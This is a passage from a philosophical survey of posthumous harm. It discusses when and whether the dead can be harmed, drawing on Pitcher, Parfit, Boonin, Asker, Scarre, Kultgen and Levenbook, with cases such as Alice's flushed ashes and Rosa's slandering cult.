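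### Putting the harm after death

The alternative is to reject premise 2 and say that Alice suffers the harm when Ted acts. Some philosophers have tried to do this while keeping the existence requirement, by finding something that survives her. Daniel Sperling proposes a "Human Subject", which always exists, though not physically. In earlier work, described in *Value after death* (2022), Christopher Frugé suggested that people go on existing after death as abstract objects, which would mean that Alice changes from a physical person into something more like a number.

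Both proposals supply a subject, but it is a poor candidate for a victim. It isn't conscious, and it doesn't seem to be the sort of thing that can do well or badly. Heathwood asks how Alice could turn into such a thing, and, if she doesn't, why harming it would count as harming her. A philosopher who thinks the past is as real as the present can more easily hold that Alice exists, since she is located at an earlier time. Scarre doubts that this helps, because dodos exist in that sense too, and it would be odd to conclude that dodos are now suffering misfortune.

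Frugé later came to prefer a view that Harriet Baber also defends, on which events can be bad for Alice after her death even though neither she nor any substitute exists then. This means giving up the existence requirement. Frugé argues for it with the case of Aggie, an agricultural entrepreneur on holiday on a remote island. On Friday Aggie's company starts losing its funding, and over the weekend its contracts fall through. On Sunday a shark kills Aggie, before any of the news arrives. On Monday regulators ban the company's products one after another. Frugé finds it arbitrary to say that the harm stops when Aggie dies, or that Monday's bans harm Aggie only at some earlier time, given that Friday's losses harm Aggie on Friday.

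This is a good argument against anyone who uses one rule for dating harms in life and another for harms after death. It has much less force against someone who dates the harm of every frustrated desire to the time of the desire. On that view, Friday's losses and Monday's bans both make Aggie worse off during the years when Aggie wants the company to succeed, and the shark makes no difference. Frugé and Waluchow are therefore both objecting to the use of two rules, and applying one rule to all frustrated desires answers them both.

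Frugé also needs to explain how Alice's well-being could keep changing after she is gone. He compares it to an artwork. A composer writes a rule that turns the temperatures in various cities over five hundred years into notes, and she dies as she finishes it. The piece still gets longer every year, and it may get better or worse. Frugé calls such cases suggestive rather than decisive. The comparison is weakest in explaining how well-being can change without the person it belongs to. The piece still has living listeners who can enjoy it or be bored by it, but well-being must belong to somebody, and on Frugé's own account Alice no longer exists.

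Baber's way of dating harm has a problem even when the person harmed is alive. She holds that a frustrated desire harms people at the time the thing they want fails to happen. In Heathwood's counterexample, Fabienne has only recently become a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers. She learns that they played in the 2018 World Series and wishes they had won it, but they lost. On Baber's view, their defeat was bad for Fabienne in 2018, when she didn't yet care about baseball.

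Barbara Baum Levenbook took a different approach in a 1984 paper, which Plauché summarises in *Life, Death, and Harm* (2005). She defined harm as a loss that is bad for the loser. At the moment people cease to exist, they lose the ability to experience anything. If they can lose something at that moment, Levenbook reasoned, they should also be able to lose something an hour or a year later. She conceded "an appearance of paradox" in the idea that someone who doesn't exist now can lose something now.

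Plauché objects that she hasn't identified a subject who could suffer even the loss of life, unless the person, the loss and the death all coincide. We can grant her that loss and still resist the next step. Alice could experience things right up to her death, so there is a clear sense in which death took that ability from her. A year later she has nothing left for Ted to take. It is more natural to say that her hope for the mountain failed than that she lost something on the day he flushed the ashes, and talking about failed hopes returns us to Pitcher's account.

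Belliotti concedes more than any of these philosophers. He distinguishes a person's biological life from the life a biographer would write about, which can continue after death. Ted's act belongs in Alice's biography and makes it sadder. But Belliotti thinks that making someone's life less valuable isn't the same as harming the person, and that nobody can harm Alice once she is dead. His view avoids the dilemma by accepting its conclusion, while allowing that Ted did some damage. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks that Ted made things worse *for Alice*.

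### A harm with no date

Premise 1 assumes that the harm must have a date. Nagel questioned this in "Death", where he suggested that a person has a definite place in time but the good and bad things that happen to them need not. In Alice's case, this gives the timeless view that Ted harms her but there is no time at which she suffers the harm.

The difficulty is to say which harms have no date. Not all of them can lack one, since a headache is bad for people while they have it. Heathwood argues that unfelt harms can't all lack one either, because it is natural to say that mocking a living man behind his back is bad for him when it happens. That leaves only the harms that follow a death, and making an exception for exactly the troublesome cases looks ad hoc. On a less arbitrary version, the harm of a frustrated desire would have no date whenever the desire and the event that frustrates it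 fall at different times, whether or not a death comes between them. This treats Alice and the ten-year-old Mrs White alike, but it means that some things make a life go badly without making any part of it go badly.

Fred Feldman's account of why death is bad gives the timeless view less support than it may seem to. If Sam dies young, his whole life contains less good than it would otherwise have done, and Feldman treats this comparison as a timeless truth, like the truth that six is less than seven. But Sam's life contains less good because he misses years of pleasures, each of which would have happened at a particular time. Ted doesn't deprive Alice of any such years. Her life as a whole is worse only if her frustrated wish is itself a bad thing in it, and then we still have to explain when it was bad for her.

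The view is most attractive to people who think that degrading treatment is bad for Alice whether or not she cares about it. Pitcher uses her desire to date the harm, so if she never had a desire about such treatment, it is not obvious when in her life the harm occurred. Levenbook came to defend a view of this kind in 2013, arguing that sexual abuse degrades a woman in a coma and that abusing a corpse likewise degrades the person whose corpse it is. She deliberately left open when the harm occurs.

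Kant wrote that someone who, a century from now, "falsely repeats something evil about me injures me right now", which Heathwood reads as possibly an early version of the ante-mortem view. But Kant's reason was that a relation of pure right disregards the physical conditions of time, and Scarre infers that the injury would then exist at all times, including the age of the dinosaurs. Scarre also notes that Kant's German verb is closer to "offends" or "abuses" than to "injures". If so, Kant may have meant a wrong rather than a harm, and it is easier to accept that a wrong has no date beyond that of the deed. Someone who thinks that Ted wronged Alice probably won't feel they must also work out how old she was at the time.

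## Which desires count and how much harm can follow a death

Pitcher held that an event harms people when it is contrary to one of their more important desires or interests. Later defenders of posthumous harm mostly work with a simpler claim, the desire principle, which Asker states roughly as follows:

> An event E harms a person B if (1) B wants P to be true, and (2) E makes P false.

Here P might be the proposition that Alice's ashes are scattered at the top of her favourite mountain. Ted makes P false, so he harms her. The principle gives only a sufficient condition for harm, so pain or false belief might also harm people, whatever they want. That is enough for Pitcher, because there is posthumous harm if even one event after a death meets a sufficient condition for harm. He can also exclude as many desires as he likes, such as a man's desire to spend his life counting blades of grass,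 as long as some desires about what happens after death still count.

Ted's brother might have flushed the ashes away if Ted hadn't. In that case, Ted would still have made P false, but Alice would be no worse off than she would have been without him. Asker assumes that harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and so reads into the principle the further condition that, without E, P would have been true and B would still have wanted it.

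Boonin defends the desire principle by appealing to unfelt harm. As Chan sets out his argument, unfelt harm is possible; if it is possible, the desire principle is true; and if the principle is true, an act can harm someone who is already dead. The second step is the weak one because, as Chan points out, an objective-list theorist could instead explain unfelt harm by counting honest relationships as good in themselves. She thinks Boonin's conclusion would still hold, since an objective list can also allow for posthumous harm. But the value of honest friendship, which explains why Nagel's betrayed man is unfortunate, does not obviously explain how Ted could harm Alice, who has no friendships left when he acts.

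### Desires about other people and distant things

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sorry for the stranger and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. Parfit finds it implausible that the recovery makes his own life go better. Presumably the stranger's death would not have made Parfit's life go worse either, even though it would have frustrated his desire.

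One response is to count only people's desires about their own lives. Parfit calls this the Success Theory, and it leaves room for posthumous harm. Suppose an exile wants above all to have been a good parent, and his children's lives go badly after he dies because of mistakes he made in bringing them up. His life has failed in one of the ways he cared about most. Parfit sees no reason for it to matter that he was dead by then, since as an exile he would never have found out even if he had lived. But if an avalanche kills one of the children, the Success Theory doesn't count this as bad for the exile, however much he wanted the child to live.

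This is awkward for Pitcher, because William Berkeley's early death is much more like the avalanche than like the result of bad parenting. If the Success Theory is right, Pitcher's most developed example isn't a case of harm to the father. It wouldn't help to say that the father wants to be *a man whose son lives to old age*. Parfit rejects this kind of rewording because it could turn a desire about anything into a desire about one's own life. When Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later cut one more cheek, but that is hardly an event in Confucius's life.

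Overvold (1980) sets a stricter limit in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*. A desire for some outcome bears on a person's self-interest only if it is logically impossible for the outcome to obtain at a time when the person doesn't exist. Alice's ashes can reach a mountain when she no longer exists, so her wish doesn't count, and neither do nearly all wishes people have about what happens after they die. Overvold proposed this restriction to make sense of self-sacrifice. If what is best for people is whatever they most want when fully informed, then someone who knowingly gives up everything for others is doing what is best for himself, which makes self-sacrifice impossible.

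In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, Brandt finds it counterintuitive to require that people be alive when their desires are satisfied. The restriction also seems to exclude too many desires of living people. People can mock a man whether or not he exists at the time, so his desire that nobody mock him fails Overvold's test even while he is alive. Anyone who adopts the test to rule out posthumous harm will therefore have trouble saying that the mockery harms Nagel's man.

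Douglas Portmore argued in 2007 that desire theorists must count only desires that pertain to a person's own life, and that nobody had found a plausible way to do this while still including desires for things like posthumous prestige. Scarre replies in *The vulnerability of the dead* that how remote a desire is from a person's life depends on how far the person identifies with what they want. He imagines a woman who has made saving Venice a large part of her reason for living. If the city sinks a few years after her death, he thinks, her life has been less successful, even though her desire was about the city and not herself.

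Scarre also rejects Brad Hooker's test, on which a desire counts toward a person's well-being only if that person is an essential part of the description of what is desired. Aristotle presumably wanted his son Nicomachus to be happy. If he loved Nicomachus for the boy's own sake, and not as "my son", then on Hooker's test Nicomachus's later happiness makes no difference to Aristotle's well-being. A more possessive father's desire would pass the test. It does seem perverse to exclude the less selfish kind of love, and if Scarre is right about this, Pitcher can use the Berkeley example again.

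Scarre thinks it would be very odd to care what other people think of us only while we are alive. Someone who loves and respects her friends hopes they will keep thinking well of her, and she doesn't usually limit that hope to her lifetime. This seems right about most people, but it is stronger evidence that they care about their posthumous reputation than that they are right to think a good one benefits them.

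Scarre's test gives the right result for Parfit's stranger, since a moment's sympathy isn't a project. It also allows for self-sacrifice, which was Overvold's worry. Scarre accepts that the woman who lived for Venice might have had a better life with wider interests, even if the city survives, so she may still have sacrificed something for it. The test fits Alice less well, because wanting one's ashes on a mountain is hardly a project either. But her wish concerns her own remains, and Heathwood thinks the treatment of a person's remains is intuitively about that person. He also suggests counting aims instead of desires, in which case Alice's wish would count if she did something to bring it about, such as telling Ted. The desire principle is only a sufficient condition, so Pitcher's defenders don't need a single test that sorts every desire correctly. They can say that there is more than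 one way for a desire to be connected closely enough to a person to count.

### When people change their minds

For years, Chris has wanted to listen to rock music on his fiftieth birthday. A week beforehand his tastes start to change, and on the day he wants easy listening, which his friends play for him. They have frustrated a desire he had for years, so the desire principle implies that they have harmed him.

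The simplest repair is to count a desire about the future only if the person still has it when the time comes. Choo (2025) defends a view with this result in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*. In one of Choo's cases, Gary loves Japanese culture at twenty-one and joins a Japanese company hoping to be sent to Japan. He has lost interest by his late twenties, and the company sends him there when he is thirty. Choo thinks that living there does not in itself make Gary better off. If the reason is that he no longer has the desire, then Alice's wish doesn't count either, because the dead don't want anything. But Gary changed his mind and Alice didn't, so the example by itself can't show that the two cases should be treated the same way.

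Boonin begins his solution by observing that many desires are *conditional on their own persistence*. Chris may want rock music at fifty only if he still wants it then. When he stops wanting it, the desire lapses, and nothing his friends play can frustrate it. Alice's wish can't be conditional like this, because she knew she wouldn't want anything by the time Ted had her ashes. But some desires about one's own later life aren't conditional either, so this distinction doesn't neatly separate the two cases. As a young man, Parfit wanted to become a poet whether or not he would still want to when he grew up. A Buddhist may likewise want to remain one in old age even if she has lost her faith by then.

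Boonin distinguishes two senses of harm for these desires. An act harms someone in the *whole-life* sense if it leaves the desires they have over their whole life less satisfied, and in the *remaining-life* sense if it leaves the desires they have from that time on less satisfied. If Chris's old desire was unconditional, the easy listening makes his life as a whole go worse in this respect, but it makes the rest of his life go better. Boonin finds this acceptable and thinks the verdict seemed absurd only because we were thinking of the rest of Chris's life. Alice has no remaining life, so Ted can harm her only in the whole-life sense.

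Asker doubts that this deals with every case. Andy first wants Maya Angelou's poem "Still I Rise" at his eightieth birthday party, but after careful thought he decides on her "On Aging" instead. Both desires are unconditional. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to have any desires about poetry, and his family recites "On Aging". On Boonin's account, they have frustrated one past desire and satisfied another, and both effects are of the whole-life kind. If the two desires were equally strong, the account implies that his family's choice of poem makes no difference to Andy. Yet it seems clear that they should pick the one he last wanted. The same is true of Alex, who similarly changes his mind about a poem for his funeral.

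Asker therefore adds a third condition to the principle, that B will not abandon the desire before the time comes. Luper also favours this condition. To abandon a desire is to change one's mind, whether consciously or not. Andy's stroke and Alex's death ended their desires without changing their minds. Asker compares abandoning a desire to rewriting a will, which cancels the old will even if it was to hold "no matter what". Parfit's case of a young Russian socialist might seem to be a counterexample. The socialist makes his wife promise never to let him keep the land he will inherit, and in middle age he begs her to release him from the promise. Many people think she should refuse. Asker suspects they are thinking of the poor who would get the land, since the promise seems much less binding if the young man wanted to keep the land and the older one wants to give it away.

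Boonin finds the third condition ad hoc. Portmore objects that if Alex kept switching between the poems, the harm would depend on which one he preferred on the day he died. Portmore also finds it implausible that a passion someone held for decades should not matter because a sudden infatuation displaced it. Asker answers that a sufficient condition for harm doesn't imply that frustrating an abandoned desire is harmless. Adding that the desire must be long-standing and stable can solve the problem of switching.

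This is enough to defend the existence of posthumous harm, but it weakens the explanation of Andy's case. The family has more reason to read "On Aging" only if his earlier desire counts for less, and the modified principle allows that it may count just as much. To explain the case, Asker needs the stronger claim that abandoned desires matter less, and Portmore's objections apply to that claim.

Heathwood describes a case in which the reason for losing a desire seems not to matter. A six-year-old boy wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, even if he no longer wants to by then. He later loses the desire because he hits his head, not because he changes his mind. It still seems that nobody need act on the desire when he turns fifty. Asker could reply that a six-year-old's wishes are rarely stable enough to count. If a woman with settled views about her burial loses them through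 dementia, it is much more natural to think that her family should respect them.

### Whether a past harm is a reason to act

Alternatively, perhaps ignoring the old desire does harm the man of fifty, but the harm belongs to his childhood. Nobody would then need to take him to a fairground, because people may rationally disregard harms that are over. Heathwood supports this with a case of Parfit's. A patient learns that he either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of equally painful surgery tomorrow. He won't remember the surgery either way. He should apparently hope for the ten hours, although that is a much greater harm.

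But on the ante-mortem view, the harm to Alice is also in the past. Ted could accept everything Pitcher says about her and still ask why he should bother to climb the mountain.

Heathwood suggests several replies. Perhaps other people shouldn't prefer for the patient what he may prefer for himself about his own pain. A bias towards the future may make sense for pain but not for frustrated desires. And past harms may matter less than future ones but still matter. This last reply seems the strongest. The patient disregards yesterday's pain because the alternative is pain tomorrow, but Alice is dead, so sparing her a past harm doesn't expose her to a future one. If the patient could settle whether he had suffered for ten hours yesterday or not at all, it would be strange for him not to care. Ted is in a similar position, since it is still up to him whether Alice's wish was going to come true.

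In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper examines a related argument. Its premise is Parfit's thesis that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and its conclusion is that it doesn't matter how events after our deaths affect our desires. Luper finds an equivocation in the argument, so Parfit can hold the thesis without accepting the conclusion. In any case, Alice kept caring about the mountain for as long as she could care about anything.

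If past harms give reasons, we have to weigh them against the needs of the living. Chan reports that Boonin would weigh them by the strength of the desires involved, and wishes Boonin had said more. In the late 1700s, for example, the cemeteries of Paris were overflowing, so the city moved the bones to the Catacombs, where tourists now look at them. This benefited the living, but the great many people whose bones were moved would probably have objected.

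### Rosa and the cult

Small harms can also add up within a single life, and Kultgen uses this to argue that there is no posthumous harm at all. Rosa dies contented at a hundred, having achieved everything she set out to do. Her only desire about what would happen after her death was a weak wish that whenever people spoke of her, they would say only good things. Most people soon forget her, but her neighbours think she was the Antichrist and start a cult whose members speak ill of her every day, perhaps for thousands of years.

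Kultgen gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Say that each year of Rosa's life was worth 1,000 points to her, which makes 100,000 points in all. The cult has 100 members, and each insults her once a day, which comes to 36,500 insults a year. Each insult does a thousandth of a point of harm, about as much as losing half a minute of one of her good days. The cult therefore costs her 36.5 points a year, and after *t* years her total is

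100,000 − 36.5*t*.

This falls below zero after about 2,740 years. If the insults were less harmful, it would only take longer. If the cult lasts long enough, Rosa will turn out to have had a life that wasn't worth living, although she enjoyed it to the end. Kultgen thinks we should reject posthumous harm rather than accept this.

These figures date the harm to the time of the insults, as the post-mortem view does. On the ante-mortem view the total is the same, but the harm falls in the years when Rosa has the desire. Suppose she forms it at sixty and the cult lasts 2,740 years. About 100,000 points of harm then fall in her last forty years, or 2,500 a year against 1,000 points of good. She is 1,500 points down every year while feeling wonderful, which is no easier to believe. A friend who had kept her from forming the desire would also have done her as much good as everything else in her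 life put together.

Kultgen adds that a man a few hours from the end of a splendid life couldn't reasonably fear that it will turn out not to have been worth living. A thirty-year-old can reasonably fear that, because things could still go badly in the decades left.

An obvious reply is that the first insult has already frustrated Rosa's desire, so the rest can do no further harm. Some desires do work like this. If someone wants a parcel to arrive by three o'clock today, it can be late only once. To show that not all desires do, Kultgen describes Michael and Dwight, who for five years want equally strongly that their partners not cheat on them. Michael's partner kisses someone else once. Dwight's partner cheats fifty times during a long affair. Neither man ever finds out or feels any effects. If unfelt harm exists, Dwight has surely suffered more of it. We could say that his one desire was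 frustrated to a greater degree, or that he had many similar desires and each infidelity frustrated a different one. But Kultgen points out that we could say the same about Rosa.

The idea of degrees may help Pitcher more than Kultgen allows. A desire can fail more or less badly, but perhaps only up to a limit. When the cult has said nothing but evil of Rosa for a thousand years, her desire has failed about as badly as it can. Since the desire was weak, even its complete failure shouldn't be a great harm.

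Kultgen replies that a limit would make two otherwise identical insults differ in harm only because one came later in the series. A travelling salesperson moves to a new region every three months for thirty years, and an enemy follows, secretly slandering the salesperson to each new set of friends. Kultgen sees no reason why the later slanders should do less harm than the earlier ones. That seems right in this case, but each slander makes new people think less of the salesperson. The cult's members mostly repeat to each other what they already believe. This repetition reduces the harm but doesn't clearly limit it, because new generations join the cult.

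A defender might say instead that no amount of posthumous harm can outweigh the good in a life while it is lived. Kultgen answers that, on this view, an infinite amount of posthumous harm would be less bad for Rosa than the slightest dip in a moment of euphoria. Hardly anyone who thinks Ted harmed Alice thinks the harm was that trivial. As Scarre remarks of Priam, people tend to care less about the distant future, but this doesn't help the defender much, because Kultgen can stipulate that Rosa minds an insult in the year 4000 as much as one at her funeral.

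A better reply gives up Kultgen's assumption that harms add up. Parfit compares fifty superb years with an endless life in which each day is only just worth living. If we add up the good in each day, the endless life eventually contains more. Parfit doesn't believe that it would be better for him, so he prefers theories that consider what people want for their lives as a whole. Rosa would surely choose her own life, even with the cult, over a mediocre life that nobody insulted afterwards. Alice would choose a life after which her ashes reach the mountain over the same life after which Ted puts them down the toilet. On this approach, we can say that Ted harmed Alice without saying that the cult ruined Rosa's life.

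Another reason to blame the adding is that it causes the same problem for the living. On the invented figures, it takes 100 million insults to cancel out the good in Rosa's life. A very famous woman might attract that many while she is alive, without hearing or being affected by any of them. If unfelt insults harm the living and all harms add up, her excellent life isn't worth living either, even if the dead can't be harmed. Partridge could avoid both results, since he rejected unfelt harm altogether. Kultgen proposes only that we distrust our intuitions about unfelt harm after death, which doesn't avoid the result for the famous woman.

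### Degradation without desire

An account of posthumous harm that doesn't rely on desires would avoid the problem of which desires count. In *Welfare and Harm After Death*, Levenbook (2013) argues against a thesis she calls "Mortality-Bounded Welfare", that no event after a person's life ends can be bad for that person's welfare. Her comparison between abusing a corpse and abusing a woman in a coma relies on the claim that degradation is bad in itself for people, even when they are unaware of it.

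The woman in the coma still exists, as Nagel's betrayed man does, so the comparison can't by itself show that the dead can be harmed. Levenbook answers that some human conditions have what she calls "residual boundaries", so a person can be in them because of events that happen after the person has ceased to exist. She argues that rights have such boundaries too. A living person's right determines which behaviour by others would violate it, and some of that behaviour may occur after the person's death. *Welfare and Harm After Death* defends the claim that later events can affect a person's welfare, which many people regard as only a necessary condition for harm. It doesn't offer this as a complete case for posthumous harm.

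Heathwood raises a general objection to accounts of this kind, which he takes from Peter Railton. Railton thought that what is good in itself for people must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware, and that any other view would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". The corresponding demand is that what is bad for people must be something they would mind. Most people would hate the thought of anyone abusing their corpse, so Levenbook's account usually meets this demand. But in those cases a desire theorist can reach the same verdict by pointing to the same aversion. The two accounts disagree about a woman who has thought calmly about what might happen to her corpse and doesn't care. Levenbook's account implies that the abuse is bad for her anyway. The abuser has done something vile, but it is hard to explain why this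 makes her worse off.
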